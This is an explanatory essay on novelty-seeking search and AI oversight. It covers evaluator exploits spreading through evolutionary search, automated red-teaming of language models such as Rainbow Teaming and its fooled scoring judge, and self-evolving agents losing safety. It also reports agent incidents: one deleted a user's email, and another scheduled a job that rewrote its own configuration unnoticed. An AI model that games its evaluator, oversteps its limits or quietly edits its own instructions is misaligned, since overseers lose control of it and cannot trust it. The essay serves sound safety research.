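Independent sampling lets testers estimate from a sample how often programs will exploit the evaluator, because earlier programs don't change the odds for later ones. In an evolutionary search, one program's exploit can spread through its descendants. In the worst run of the scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. Keeping the population varied might slow this spread, because the exploit would have to reach every island. But it might also protect an exploit that a better program would otherwise have replaced.

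Researchers could separate these effects by comparing three searches that use the same model, the same number of tokens and the same checks. One would sample programs independently, another would repeatedly edit the single best program, and the third would edit programs from a varied population. Comparing the first two would show how much building on earlier programs helps, and comparing the last two would show how much variety helps. Counting the exploits in each search would show whether variety slows their spread or helps them persist.

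## Can searching for novelty help people oversee AI systems?

Searching for novelty can also help people oversee AI systems if they use it to look for failures. They reward a testing program for finding new behavior and leave the system being tested unchanged, so the search doesn't make that system less predictable. Overseers can then discover surprising behavior before users encounter it.

Suppose an assistant always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10,000 requests in real use. If testers draw 1,000 requests at random from real use, they have only about a 10% chance of including one of that kind. If they instead spread the 1,000 requests evenly over 100 kinds, including this one, they test it ten times. A single failure disproves a claim that the system never does something, so spreading tests across different kinds of request is most useful for the third grade of predictability,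 predicting a property.

A testing program rewarded only for causing failures tends to repeat whatever works, which gives testers a reason to reward variety explicitly. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to find weaknesses in another and rewarded it only for success. Across three runs, the variety of its attempts fell to between 61% and 63% of the level before training, while its success rate against the original version of the other model rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, so a short trial could have missed the decline. Tava didn't train a second attacking model with a reward for variety, so the experiment doesn't test whether such a reward would prevent the decline.

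### Rainbow Teaming

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) searched for a varied set of prompts that get unsafe answers from a language model. They sorted the prompts into a grid, with ten types of risk along one side and ten styles of prompt along the other, and used MAP-Elites to keep the best prompt found for each cell. One language model adapted stored prompts to suit other cells, and another judged whether each new prompt worked better than the one already there.

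The search stored 100 prompts, one for each combination of risk and style. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of them got unsafe answers from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the weaknesses were not confined to a few topics. This figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see unsafe answers.

The success rate alone would have been a poor measure of the archive's value. When the researchers removed a rule that discards near-copies, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, so a developer would have learned less from them.

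Samvelyan and colleagues measured coverage in a separate test that looked for trivia questions a model answers wrongly. They sorted the questions into cells by topic, length and question word, such as "who" or "when". The search filled 97% of the cells. A version that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%, with gaps mainly among the short questions, which suggests that building on old questions helped the search find new ones.

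The first version of Rainbow Teaming used a scoring model to estimate the probability that an answer was unsafe, and searched for prompts that raised that score. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search produced prompts so unusual that the scoring model began to label safe answers as unsafe. The archive filled with prompts that didn't work, but as with the false labels in ACES, the search would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the archive.

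The researchers replaced the score with a judge that compares two answers and picks the less safe one. They prefer comparisons because language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare answers than when they grade them singly, and because the search can't rank prompts that have already reached the maximum score. Samvelyan reports that the new judge was harder to fool.

Automatic judges can still overcount successes. In a separate test on cybersecurity, a different automatic judge counted every stored prompt as a success, while a human expert accepted 80% to 94% of them, depending on the model. Overseers therefore need people to check at least a sample.

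### Repairing what the search finds

Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the search 15 times against a small Llama 2 model, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the resulting archives, and kept the other three for testing. The success rate of the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on two tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point.

But the search reached a success rate of 39% when the researchers ran it again on the retrained model. The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested how well the retraining dealt with old attacks. The new search could adapt to the retrained model, as a determined attacker would. The retraining clearly helped, but an overseer who saw only the 0.3% figure would have been far too confident. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and retraining to make the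 model more robust.

An archive of prompts found against one model also doesn't reliably show what will work against others. On average, the prompts were about half as successful against other models, but the results varied widely. Prompts found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2 about 1% of the time, while those found against Vicuna 7B worked on Mistral 93% of the time.

### Comparisons with random testing

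Random testing is simple and takes little compute, so a search for varied failures is worthwhile only if it does better. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared random testing with five methods that generate many test situations to make an agent fail. They gave each method 12 hours per run and counted a failure only if a second, more robust agent succeeded in the same situation, which ruled out impossible tests.

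The table shows averages over five runs in CARLA, a driving simulator. A "crash" means the car collided or didn't reach its destination in time. The researchers grouped similar starting conditions and similar crashes to count how many kinds each method found. MDPFuzz is a fast method that focuses on situations where small changes strongly affect the agent's results.

| Testing method | Crashes | Kinds of starting conditions | Kinds of crash |
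|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 157 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Quality-diversity | 195 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Curiosity-driven | 140 | 12 | 7.4 |
| MDPFuzz | 291 | 4 | 2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they were nearly all alike. The curiosity-driven method found fewer crashes than random testing, but in a much wider range of conditions. Quality-diversity search appears to have found more crashes than random testing, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be chance.

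On two simpler tasks, random testing found more failures than either quality-diversity or curiosity-driven search. One likely reason is that random testing was faster. With a simulated walking robot, the curiosity-driven method had to train extra networks and ran about 87,000 tests, compared with about 445,000 for random testing. In the driving simulator, where each test is slow anyway, the two methods ran similar numbers of tests.

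Kang and colleagues also retrained the walking robot on the failures that each method found. After retraining on the quality-diversity failures, another quality-diversity search found 41.5% fewer failures, but random testing found 15% more than before and MDPFuzz found 31% more. As with Rainbow Teaming, the measured effect of retraining depended on which method was used to test it. Retraining reduced the failures found by all six testing methods only when it used failures from SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short any test that resembles earlier ones. Those reductions ranged from 2% to 79.5%.

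Searching for variety has worked somewhat better on language-model applications. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, ran over a million tests on chat models and in-car assistants, including two industrial systems from BMW. A typical test asked for an Italian restaurant with a minimum rating, and the search varied things like the cuisine, the politeness of the request and the number of missing words. The search rewarded requests that caused failures and differed from an archive of earlier failures.

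The better of the two diversity-seeking versions found more failures on average than random testing in 16 of 18 setups. A search with no reward for variety usually found more, but those failures were less varied. With GPT-5 in an open-source navigation assistant, for example, the search without the reward found 209 failures, the diversity-seeking version found 116, and random testing found 56.

To compare variety fairly, Sorokin and colleagues drew equal numbers of failures from each method and counted how many of the known types they covered. Averaged over all setups, the diversity-seeking search and random testing each covered 78%, while the search without the diversity reward covered 72%. The reward therefore seems to have undone the narrowing that the search caused, without making a typical batch of failures more varied than one from random testing. The diversity-seeking search still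 has a practical advantage because testers can use all the failures it finds, including the extra ones, most of which the equal samples leave out.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *DiCriTest* (2025) describes a method that rewards both danger and variety. Compared with random testing, the method raised the rate of critical situations by 172% in an aircraft collision-avoidance task, 114% in a navigation task and 37% with a walking robot, but this comparison doesn't show how much each reward contributed. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that quality-diversity search found many failures but kept altering those it had already found, so it may have missed others.

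In driving tests for *Dynasto* (2026), evolutionary search found slightly more kinds of failure than random search, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sorting the failures was useful whichever search had found them, because it reduced about 200 failures per system to about 12 patterns, few enough for a person to study one by one.

### A robot with thousands of ways to walk

A varied archive can also help a system recover from unforeseen damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to find about 13,000 gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. The descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground, in steps of a quarter from 0 to 1, which gives five values for each of six feet, or 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. For each filled cell, the archive stored the fastest gait found and its speed.

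When a real robot is damaged, it can search for a working gait without identifying what is wrong. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the actual speed, and revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that depends on a broken leg fails, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that use that leg similarly. It stops when it finds a gait that reaches more than 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

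Cully and colleagues tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing and two legs missing. This damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 meters per second to about 0.04. With the archive, the robot typically recovered to between 0.17 and 0.24 meters per second, depending on the damage. Recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight tries. Without the archive, a standard learning method that searched directly among the 36 numbers that define a gait found no gait that worked.

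Nobody could predict which gait the robot would choose after an accident, but the gait would come from the archive. An overseer could therefore watch the stored gaits in simulation and delete any that looked dangerous. This would limit the commands the robot sends to its motors, but it wouldn't fully determine the movement, because the same commands can have different effects on a damaged robot.

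One of the stored gaits shows why someone should inspect them. The cell for zero foot contact held the gait described earlier, in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues explain that this gait qualified because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot settled into its walk. An engineer planning to mount a camera on the robot's back would want to know about the gait before the robot tried it.

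### What the search can miss

Nothing directs a search toward a kind of failure that its descriptor can't express. Rainbow Teaming fixes its types of risk and style in advance, and its archive of single prompts has no cell for a weakness that appears only after a long conversation. Several different weaknesses can also fall in the same cell, where only one prompt is kept, so a successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps more than one prompt in each cell.

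A descriptor can also reward the wrong kind of difference. Sorokin and colleagues' search measures how much requests differ, so it can reward two differently worded requests that expose the same fault. Kang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with the walking robot, where SeqDivFuzz found failures from eight kinds of starting conditions, but the failures were of only two kinds.

A search that finds no failures proves little. Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the starting conditions from which different methods produced failures, so each method missed many failures that another could find. Random tests that find no failures at least put an upper limit on the failure rate, if the tests resemble real use. A search gives no such limit because it chooses its tests based on what it has already found.

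Testers also can't infer the failure rate in real use from the failures that a search finds. In the example with 100 kinds of request, 1% of the evenly spread tests fail, while real users see a failure once in 10,000 requests. Overseers need random samples of real use to predict how often failures will happen, even if a search is better at finding what can go wrong.

Open-ended search keeps producing new things without a fixed goal. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) consider the argument that it mainly helps safety because it makes other systems more robust. They call this an important case in its favor and recommend using such searches for testing and oversight. But they say the risks still need analysis, because the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict once a system has moved beyond the conditions its testers covered.

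Their reply matters most when the system under test is itself searching for novelty, because an archive of its failures would soon be out of date. Just one round of retraining made Rainbow Teaming's old prompts a misleading test. Sheth and colleagues suggest using overseers that evolve alongside the system and test the whole process as it unfolds. People would have to check those overseers too, since a search for failures can end up exploiting its judge's mistakes.

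## Is a system that never stops producing novelty unpredictable by definition?

Most of the searches described so far end when they reach a goal or use up their computing time. Some researchers want to build *open-ended systems*, which keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. Sheth and colleagues argue that such systems are inherently unpredictable, because novelty is part of their definition. Their argument works for an observer who stops watching, but it doesn't settle how well an overseer who keeps watching can predict the system, or whether its new products will be harmful.

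### Choosing incentives instead of results

Ecoffet and colleagues explain the problem of control by distinguishing the *ideal objective* (what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt), the *explicit incentives* (what the search rewards), and the *agent incentives* (the agents' own goals, if the search produces agents that can learn).

Their main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if its purpose were to produce beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive in evolution was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection to that purpose. Human desires differ from both the purpose and the incentive. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

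The designer of an open-ended search can only guess which incentives will lead to good results, so the explicit incentives are further from the ideal objective than in an ordinary search. A small change to these incentives may have effects that nobody can predict, because the effects pass through many generations of interacting agents.

People have had mixed results when trying to control living things. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and, within 30 generations, produced tame foxes, so people can reshape what an open-ended process has produced. Interventions in whole ecosystems have often gone badly. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great damage and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for.

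Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, expected safety work on open-ended search to look much like safety work on reinforcement learning. He thought the problems were of the same kind but differed in difficulty. The CoastRunners boat is evidence for his view, since its explicit incentive, the game score, also differed from what its designers wanted. They could have fixed this by rewarding finishing the race, but the designer of an open-ended search often can't do the same because the result can't be named in advance.

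### A definition with two conditions

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gave the formal definition of open-endedness that Sheth and colleagues adopt. A system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as designs, proofs or game strategies. An observer uses the artifacts up to time t to form a predictive model, Mₜ. The loss L(Mₜ, Aᵤ) measures how badly that model predicts the artifact that appears at time u, and E is the average over chance.

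The system is *novel* if, for any times t < u, there is a still later time v at which

E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)] > E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)]

Both sides use the same model, Mₜ, so this condition describes an observer who stopped learning at time t. However hard an artifact is for that observer to predict, a harder one will come later.

The system is *learnable* if, for all times t < u < v,

E[L(Mᵤ, Aᵥ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)]

A system is open-ended if its later artifacts are harder for an observer to predict than its earlier ones, and if an observer who has seen more of them predicts the same artifact better. The noisy TV fails the first condition, because once an observer has learned that the screen shows static, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

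Hughes and colleagues illustrate the definition with a student reading a research lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even harder, but each paper the student reads makes the later ones less surprising.

The answer depends on who is watching and for how long. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows everything about flight. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a virtual world with 25 billion task variants. AdA did not reach the ideal of producing novelty forever. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended only over that period.

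### Does the definition imply unpredictability?

Sheth and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is "structurally part" of open-endedness. This follows directly from the novelty condition if the observer stops learning, but most overseers can keep watching the system and learning from it.

A person in an endless corridor tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go one meter forward or back. The best guess about any later position is the last position an observer saw, and the average squared error of that guess equals the number of steps between the two. An observer who stops watching after step 10 has an average squared error of 1 for step 11, 10 for step 20 and 100 for step 110. The walk is novel because the error keeps growing for later steps. It is also learnable because watching longer reduces the error, which for step 110 falls to 10 if the observer watches until step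 100.

This walk meets the definition of open-ended, though few people would call it creative. An observer who watches every step can always predict the next position to within a meter. The observer also knows that the walker will never leave the corridor, which is an example of the third grade of predictability, predicting a property.

However, the definition doesn't guarantee that watching will be enough. The table shows what happens if the step length changes in a way the observer knows about. In all three cases, the walk is both novel and learnable.

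| Length of each step | Error about the distant future, for an observer who stops watching | Error about the next step, for an observer who keeps watching |
|---|---|---|
| Always one meter | Grows without limit | Stays the same |
| Slowly shrinking (1/√n meters at step n) | Grows without limit | Shrinks toward zero |
| Steadily lengthening | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Learnability means only that seeing more of what a system has produced helps an observer predict what it will produce next. If the steps keep getting larger, an observer can learn from every one and still get worse at predicting the next. Whether oversight can keep up therefore depends on how much the system changes between inspections, which the definition does not specify.

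The definition also leaves open whether new artifacts will be harmful. Sheth and colleagues measure harm separately from prediction error. They define the risk of a future artifact as its expected harm, given what the observer knows, and say that a safety certificate fails if an earlier artifact falls below the acceptable risk and a later one exceeds it. Novelty alone doesn't imply such a failure. A system that produced increasingly strange cap sets would meet the novelty condition without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues also give a condition for when artifacts fail to stay in line with human values, and they acknowledge that it doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

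Their worry is more convincing for a system that can produce dangerous things. Their example is a system making scientific discoveries, some of which might help people create dangerous biological agents. Even then, the system could keep making new discoveries without reaching the dangerous ones, because, as Hughes and colleagues point out, an open-ended system need not explore everything. Other researchers found strategies that beat copies of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and that were simple enough for amateurs to learn. An overseer therefore can't conclude from a long safe record that nothing dangerous is within the system's reach.

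One step in the formal argument is also mistaken. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss corresponds to a higher predicted probability, and infer that the average probability an observer gives to future artifacts must eventually fall. With the usual log loss, −log p, the assumption is true of any single artifact, but it doesn't carry over to averages:

| Probability the observer gave to what happened | Average loss | Average probability |
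|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 four times in five, 0.001 otherwise | 1.39 | 0.79 |

The second row has twice the loss but also a higher average probability, because log loss heavily penalizes rare, confident mistakes. If the 0.001 kept shrinking toward zero while the 0.99 rose, the average loss could grow without limit even as the average probability increased.

Correcting the mistake does little to reassure an overseer. An observer who is usually right but sometimes sees something they considered almost impossible may be in more danger than one who always knows the odds are even. The correction does show that "less predictable" has more than one meaning here, because a system can become easier to predict on most occasions while its rare surprises become more extreme.

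Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting what an agent will do. But a system trained on a fixed reward can still be open-ended. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples is AlphaGo, which was rewarded for winning. They count it as open-ended because its successive strategies kept surprising expert players, who could also learn from them.

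The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite are also of different kinds. In one, OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on a user's behalf, began deleting the user's email. It had been told to ask before acting, but the software dropped that instruction when the agent's working memory filled up, so the cause was a memory failure rather than a search for novelty. In another, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. That case resembles the corridor more closely, because the system kept changing without anyone noticing.

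If a system's artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, the system no longer meets the definition of open-ended for them, yet it may be the most worrying kind. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat keeping human observers informed as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. They still describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and regard steering them toward a goal without ending their open-endedness as an unsolved problem.

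### Can speed, novelty and safety all improve?

Sheth and colleagues propose a trilemma for open-ended systems. They argue that no such system can maximize speed (the rate at which it produces artifacts), novelty and safety together, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

It is plausible that nobody can maximize all three at once if people must check the artifacts. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for reviews, and a familiar design takes one hour to check while a very new one takes four. The team can check 40 familiar designs or 10 very new ones a week. If the system produces more than that, the rest must wait or go unchecked.

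The stronger claim, that improving any two must worsen the third, doesn't follow. If a better tool halves the checking time, the same team can safely accept twice as many designs, or more novel ones. A computer can check a cap set quickly, no matter how strange the program that produced it is. The trade-off depends on how much checking people can do, and it becomes less severe as checking gets easier.

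As evidence, Sheth and colleagues describe OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launching. Its registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. These figures fit the trilemma, but we can't conclude from them that speed or novelty caused the vulnerabilities, because there is no slower or less inventive registry for comparison.

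Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue for a different trilemma. They say that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-improvement, complete isolation from human input and unchanged safety. Their proof treats human safety standards as information, π*, that the original agents partly contain. If each round of training uses only data the agents produced themselves, then

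I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

where Θₜ is the state of the agents after t rounds and I measures how much that state reveals about the standards. Without outside help, the agents can lose this information but can't gain more.

The inequality also holds if the agents lose nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that they will lose some because each round trains on a limited sample, so behaviors missing from the sample get no direct reinforcement. A small sample will usually miss a safety habit that matters only in rare conversations. This is a reason for concern, but it comes from the agents' isolation rather than from novelty. Regularly checking and correcting the agents from outside would break the assumption the proof depends on.

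*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports measured declines in safety after agents modified their own models, memories, tools and ways of working. For SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, the rate of unsafe completions on one test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. According to the survey, it is still an open question whether a system can preserve a safety property without any human input. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found that no benchmark tracked safety over long periods of self-modification, so it is hard to know whether such declines continue or level off.

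Sheth and colleagues also respond to the more optimistic view that groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. They reply, reasonably, that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a long, loosely constrained run.

Others doubt that anyone can constrain open-ended systems without making them useless, or fear that too much caution will delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues respond that they want early analysis, not broad limits on development. This answers the fear of delay but not the doubt about constraints. If constraints don't work, researchers can use analysis to identify the dangerous systems but not to make them safe to deploy.

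### Running evolution again

Running an open-ended process several times and comparing the results is one way to measure how predictable it is. In 1989, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. Biologists have since run such replays on a small scale. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that overall performance often repeated, while the genetic changes behind it varied more.

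The longest of these experiments began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Researchers had followed them for over 65,000 generations by the time of the review. All 12 evolved faster growth and larger cells. Many of the same genes changed in several populations, but rarely through exactly the same mutation. The populations also differed in how well they grew on foods other than the glucose they had adapted to.

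The bacteria's growth medium contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, and its numbers grew several-fold. When researchers restarted that population from frozen samples from 16 points in its history, the ability evolved again only in restarts from generation 20,000 or later. An earlier mutation had apparently made it possible.

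Minnich and Hovde (2025) report in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that none of the other 11 populations has since acquired the ability to use citrate. One success in 12 gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 38% for the chance that a new population would acquire it, so even 12 long runs give little information about how often a rare outcome occurs. Selection can change those odds, and Blount and colleagues note that another team obtained more citrate-using bacteria by selecting intensely for the ability.

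The effects of history can also fade. In another experiment, researchers switched bacteria from the 12 populations to a different sugar, maltose, after 2,000 generations on glucose. The populations' fitness varied widely at first but became similar within 1,000 generations. Wagenaar and Adami, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, found that history also mattered less for evolving computer programs when their new environment was very different from the old one.

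The starting point can have lasting effects too. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes an experiment in Avida, a system in which self-copying programs evolve. The researchers started evolution from 914 different programs, and the way each one copied itself determined which new traits evolved later.

Reruns can also reveal changes that don't show up in a score. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved programs to classify numbers as small, large or neither. Of 1,000 runs, 529 never scored above 75%, and only three found a complete solution. The researchers then restarted each successful run 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared.

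In one of those runs, the share of restarts that succeeded jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best score stayed at 75%. The solution appeared 36 generations later. An overseer who watched only the score would not have seen that the search had come much closer to a new ability. In another run, the chance of success fell substantially along the way, so a higher score didn't always mean progress toward the solution.

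This method is too slow to serve as a warning system. Going by the stated design, the three histories needed about 37,000 restarts. Ferguson and Lalejini point out that measuring a population's chances this way takes longer than letting the original run finish.

In another experiment, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the changes as it evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, the system used MAP-Elites to find a program that could beat all the previous winners, so the task kept changing.

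Over 96 runs, the winning programs came to perform more alike against human-written opponents, but their code did not become more alike. The convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. They also trained a simple model to predict from a program's code what share of human-written opponents it would defeat or tie. The model explained 46% of the variation, although small changes in code can completely change a battle.

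In these experiments, people could often predict that performance would improve but not how. That pattern may not hold for a search that rewards only novelty. Rewarding faster growth or more victories favors the same kinds of success in every run, whereas rewarding only novelty favors whatever that run hasn't yet produced.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which researchers run an open-ended search for a fixed time, split it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies diverge. Kumar and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chance, because each run began with a different program. Researchers could also split the search at several points and record whether any copy breaks a stated limit, since the copies might produce very different artifacts and still all stay within it.

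### Keeping an open-ended search within limits

One proposed control is to let people choose which artifacts the search builds on. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which combining human choices with novelty search made the search more efficient, but the experiment didn't test whether the resulting artifacts were safer.

Human selection is also slow. Looking at a million candidates for five seconds each would take about 1,400 hours. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to do most of the choosing. The search might then exploit that model's mistakes, as happened with an early scoring model in Rainbow Teaming.

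Sheth and colleagues propose a *novelty budget*, which limits how much each artifact may differ from the one before. In the corridor, this would limit the length of each step. The next position would stay reasonably predictable and overseers would have time to react, but the budget wouldn't limit where the walker ends up, because a hundred steps of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 10.

They also suggest keeping the search within a fixed distance of behaviors that people know to be safe. This limits the total change as long as the list of safe behaviors stays fixed, but the search may then run out of new behaviors. If overseers add each behavior they approve, the permitted region can keep growing as fast as they can check. An overseer would then know that every new behavior is close to an approved one. That helps only if similar behaviors are about equally safe, but a small change in a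 robot's path can take it over a ledge.

The strictest proposal is *selective discovery*, in which a search must find what people want without ever trying what they have forbidden. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a benchmark based on MAP-Elites, in which the designer lists wanted and forbidden cells and the search must find good solutions for the wanted cells and none for the forbidden ones. In a simpler version, novelty search would look for as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall.

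Never running a forbidden candidate is harder than minimal-criteria search, which rejects a bad candidate only after running it. The search needs a reliable prediction of what each candidate will do before running it. Kumar and colleagues' model, which explained 46% of the variation in performance, might help a search skip weak programs, but it is far too inaccurate to guarantee that a forbidden one never runs. Even if a filter let through a forbidden candidate only once in 10,000 tries, a search with 10,000 tries would have about a 63% chance of running at least one.

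Neither paper reports an experiment with novelty budgets or selective discovery. Researchers could test both in simulation, where running a forbidden candidate does no damage. They could give several searches the same task and number of evaluations, vary the novelty budget or the filter, and count both the useful discoveries and the forbidden candidates that got through.
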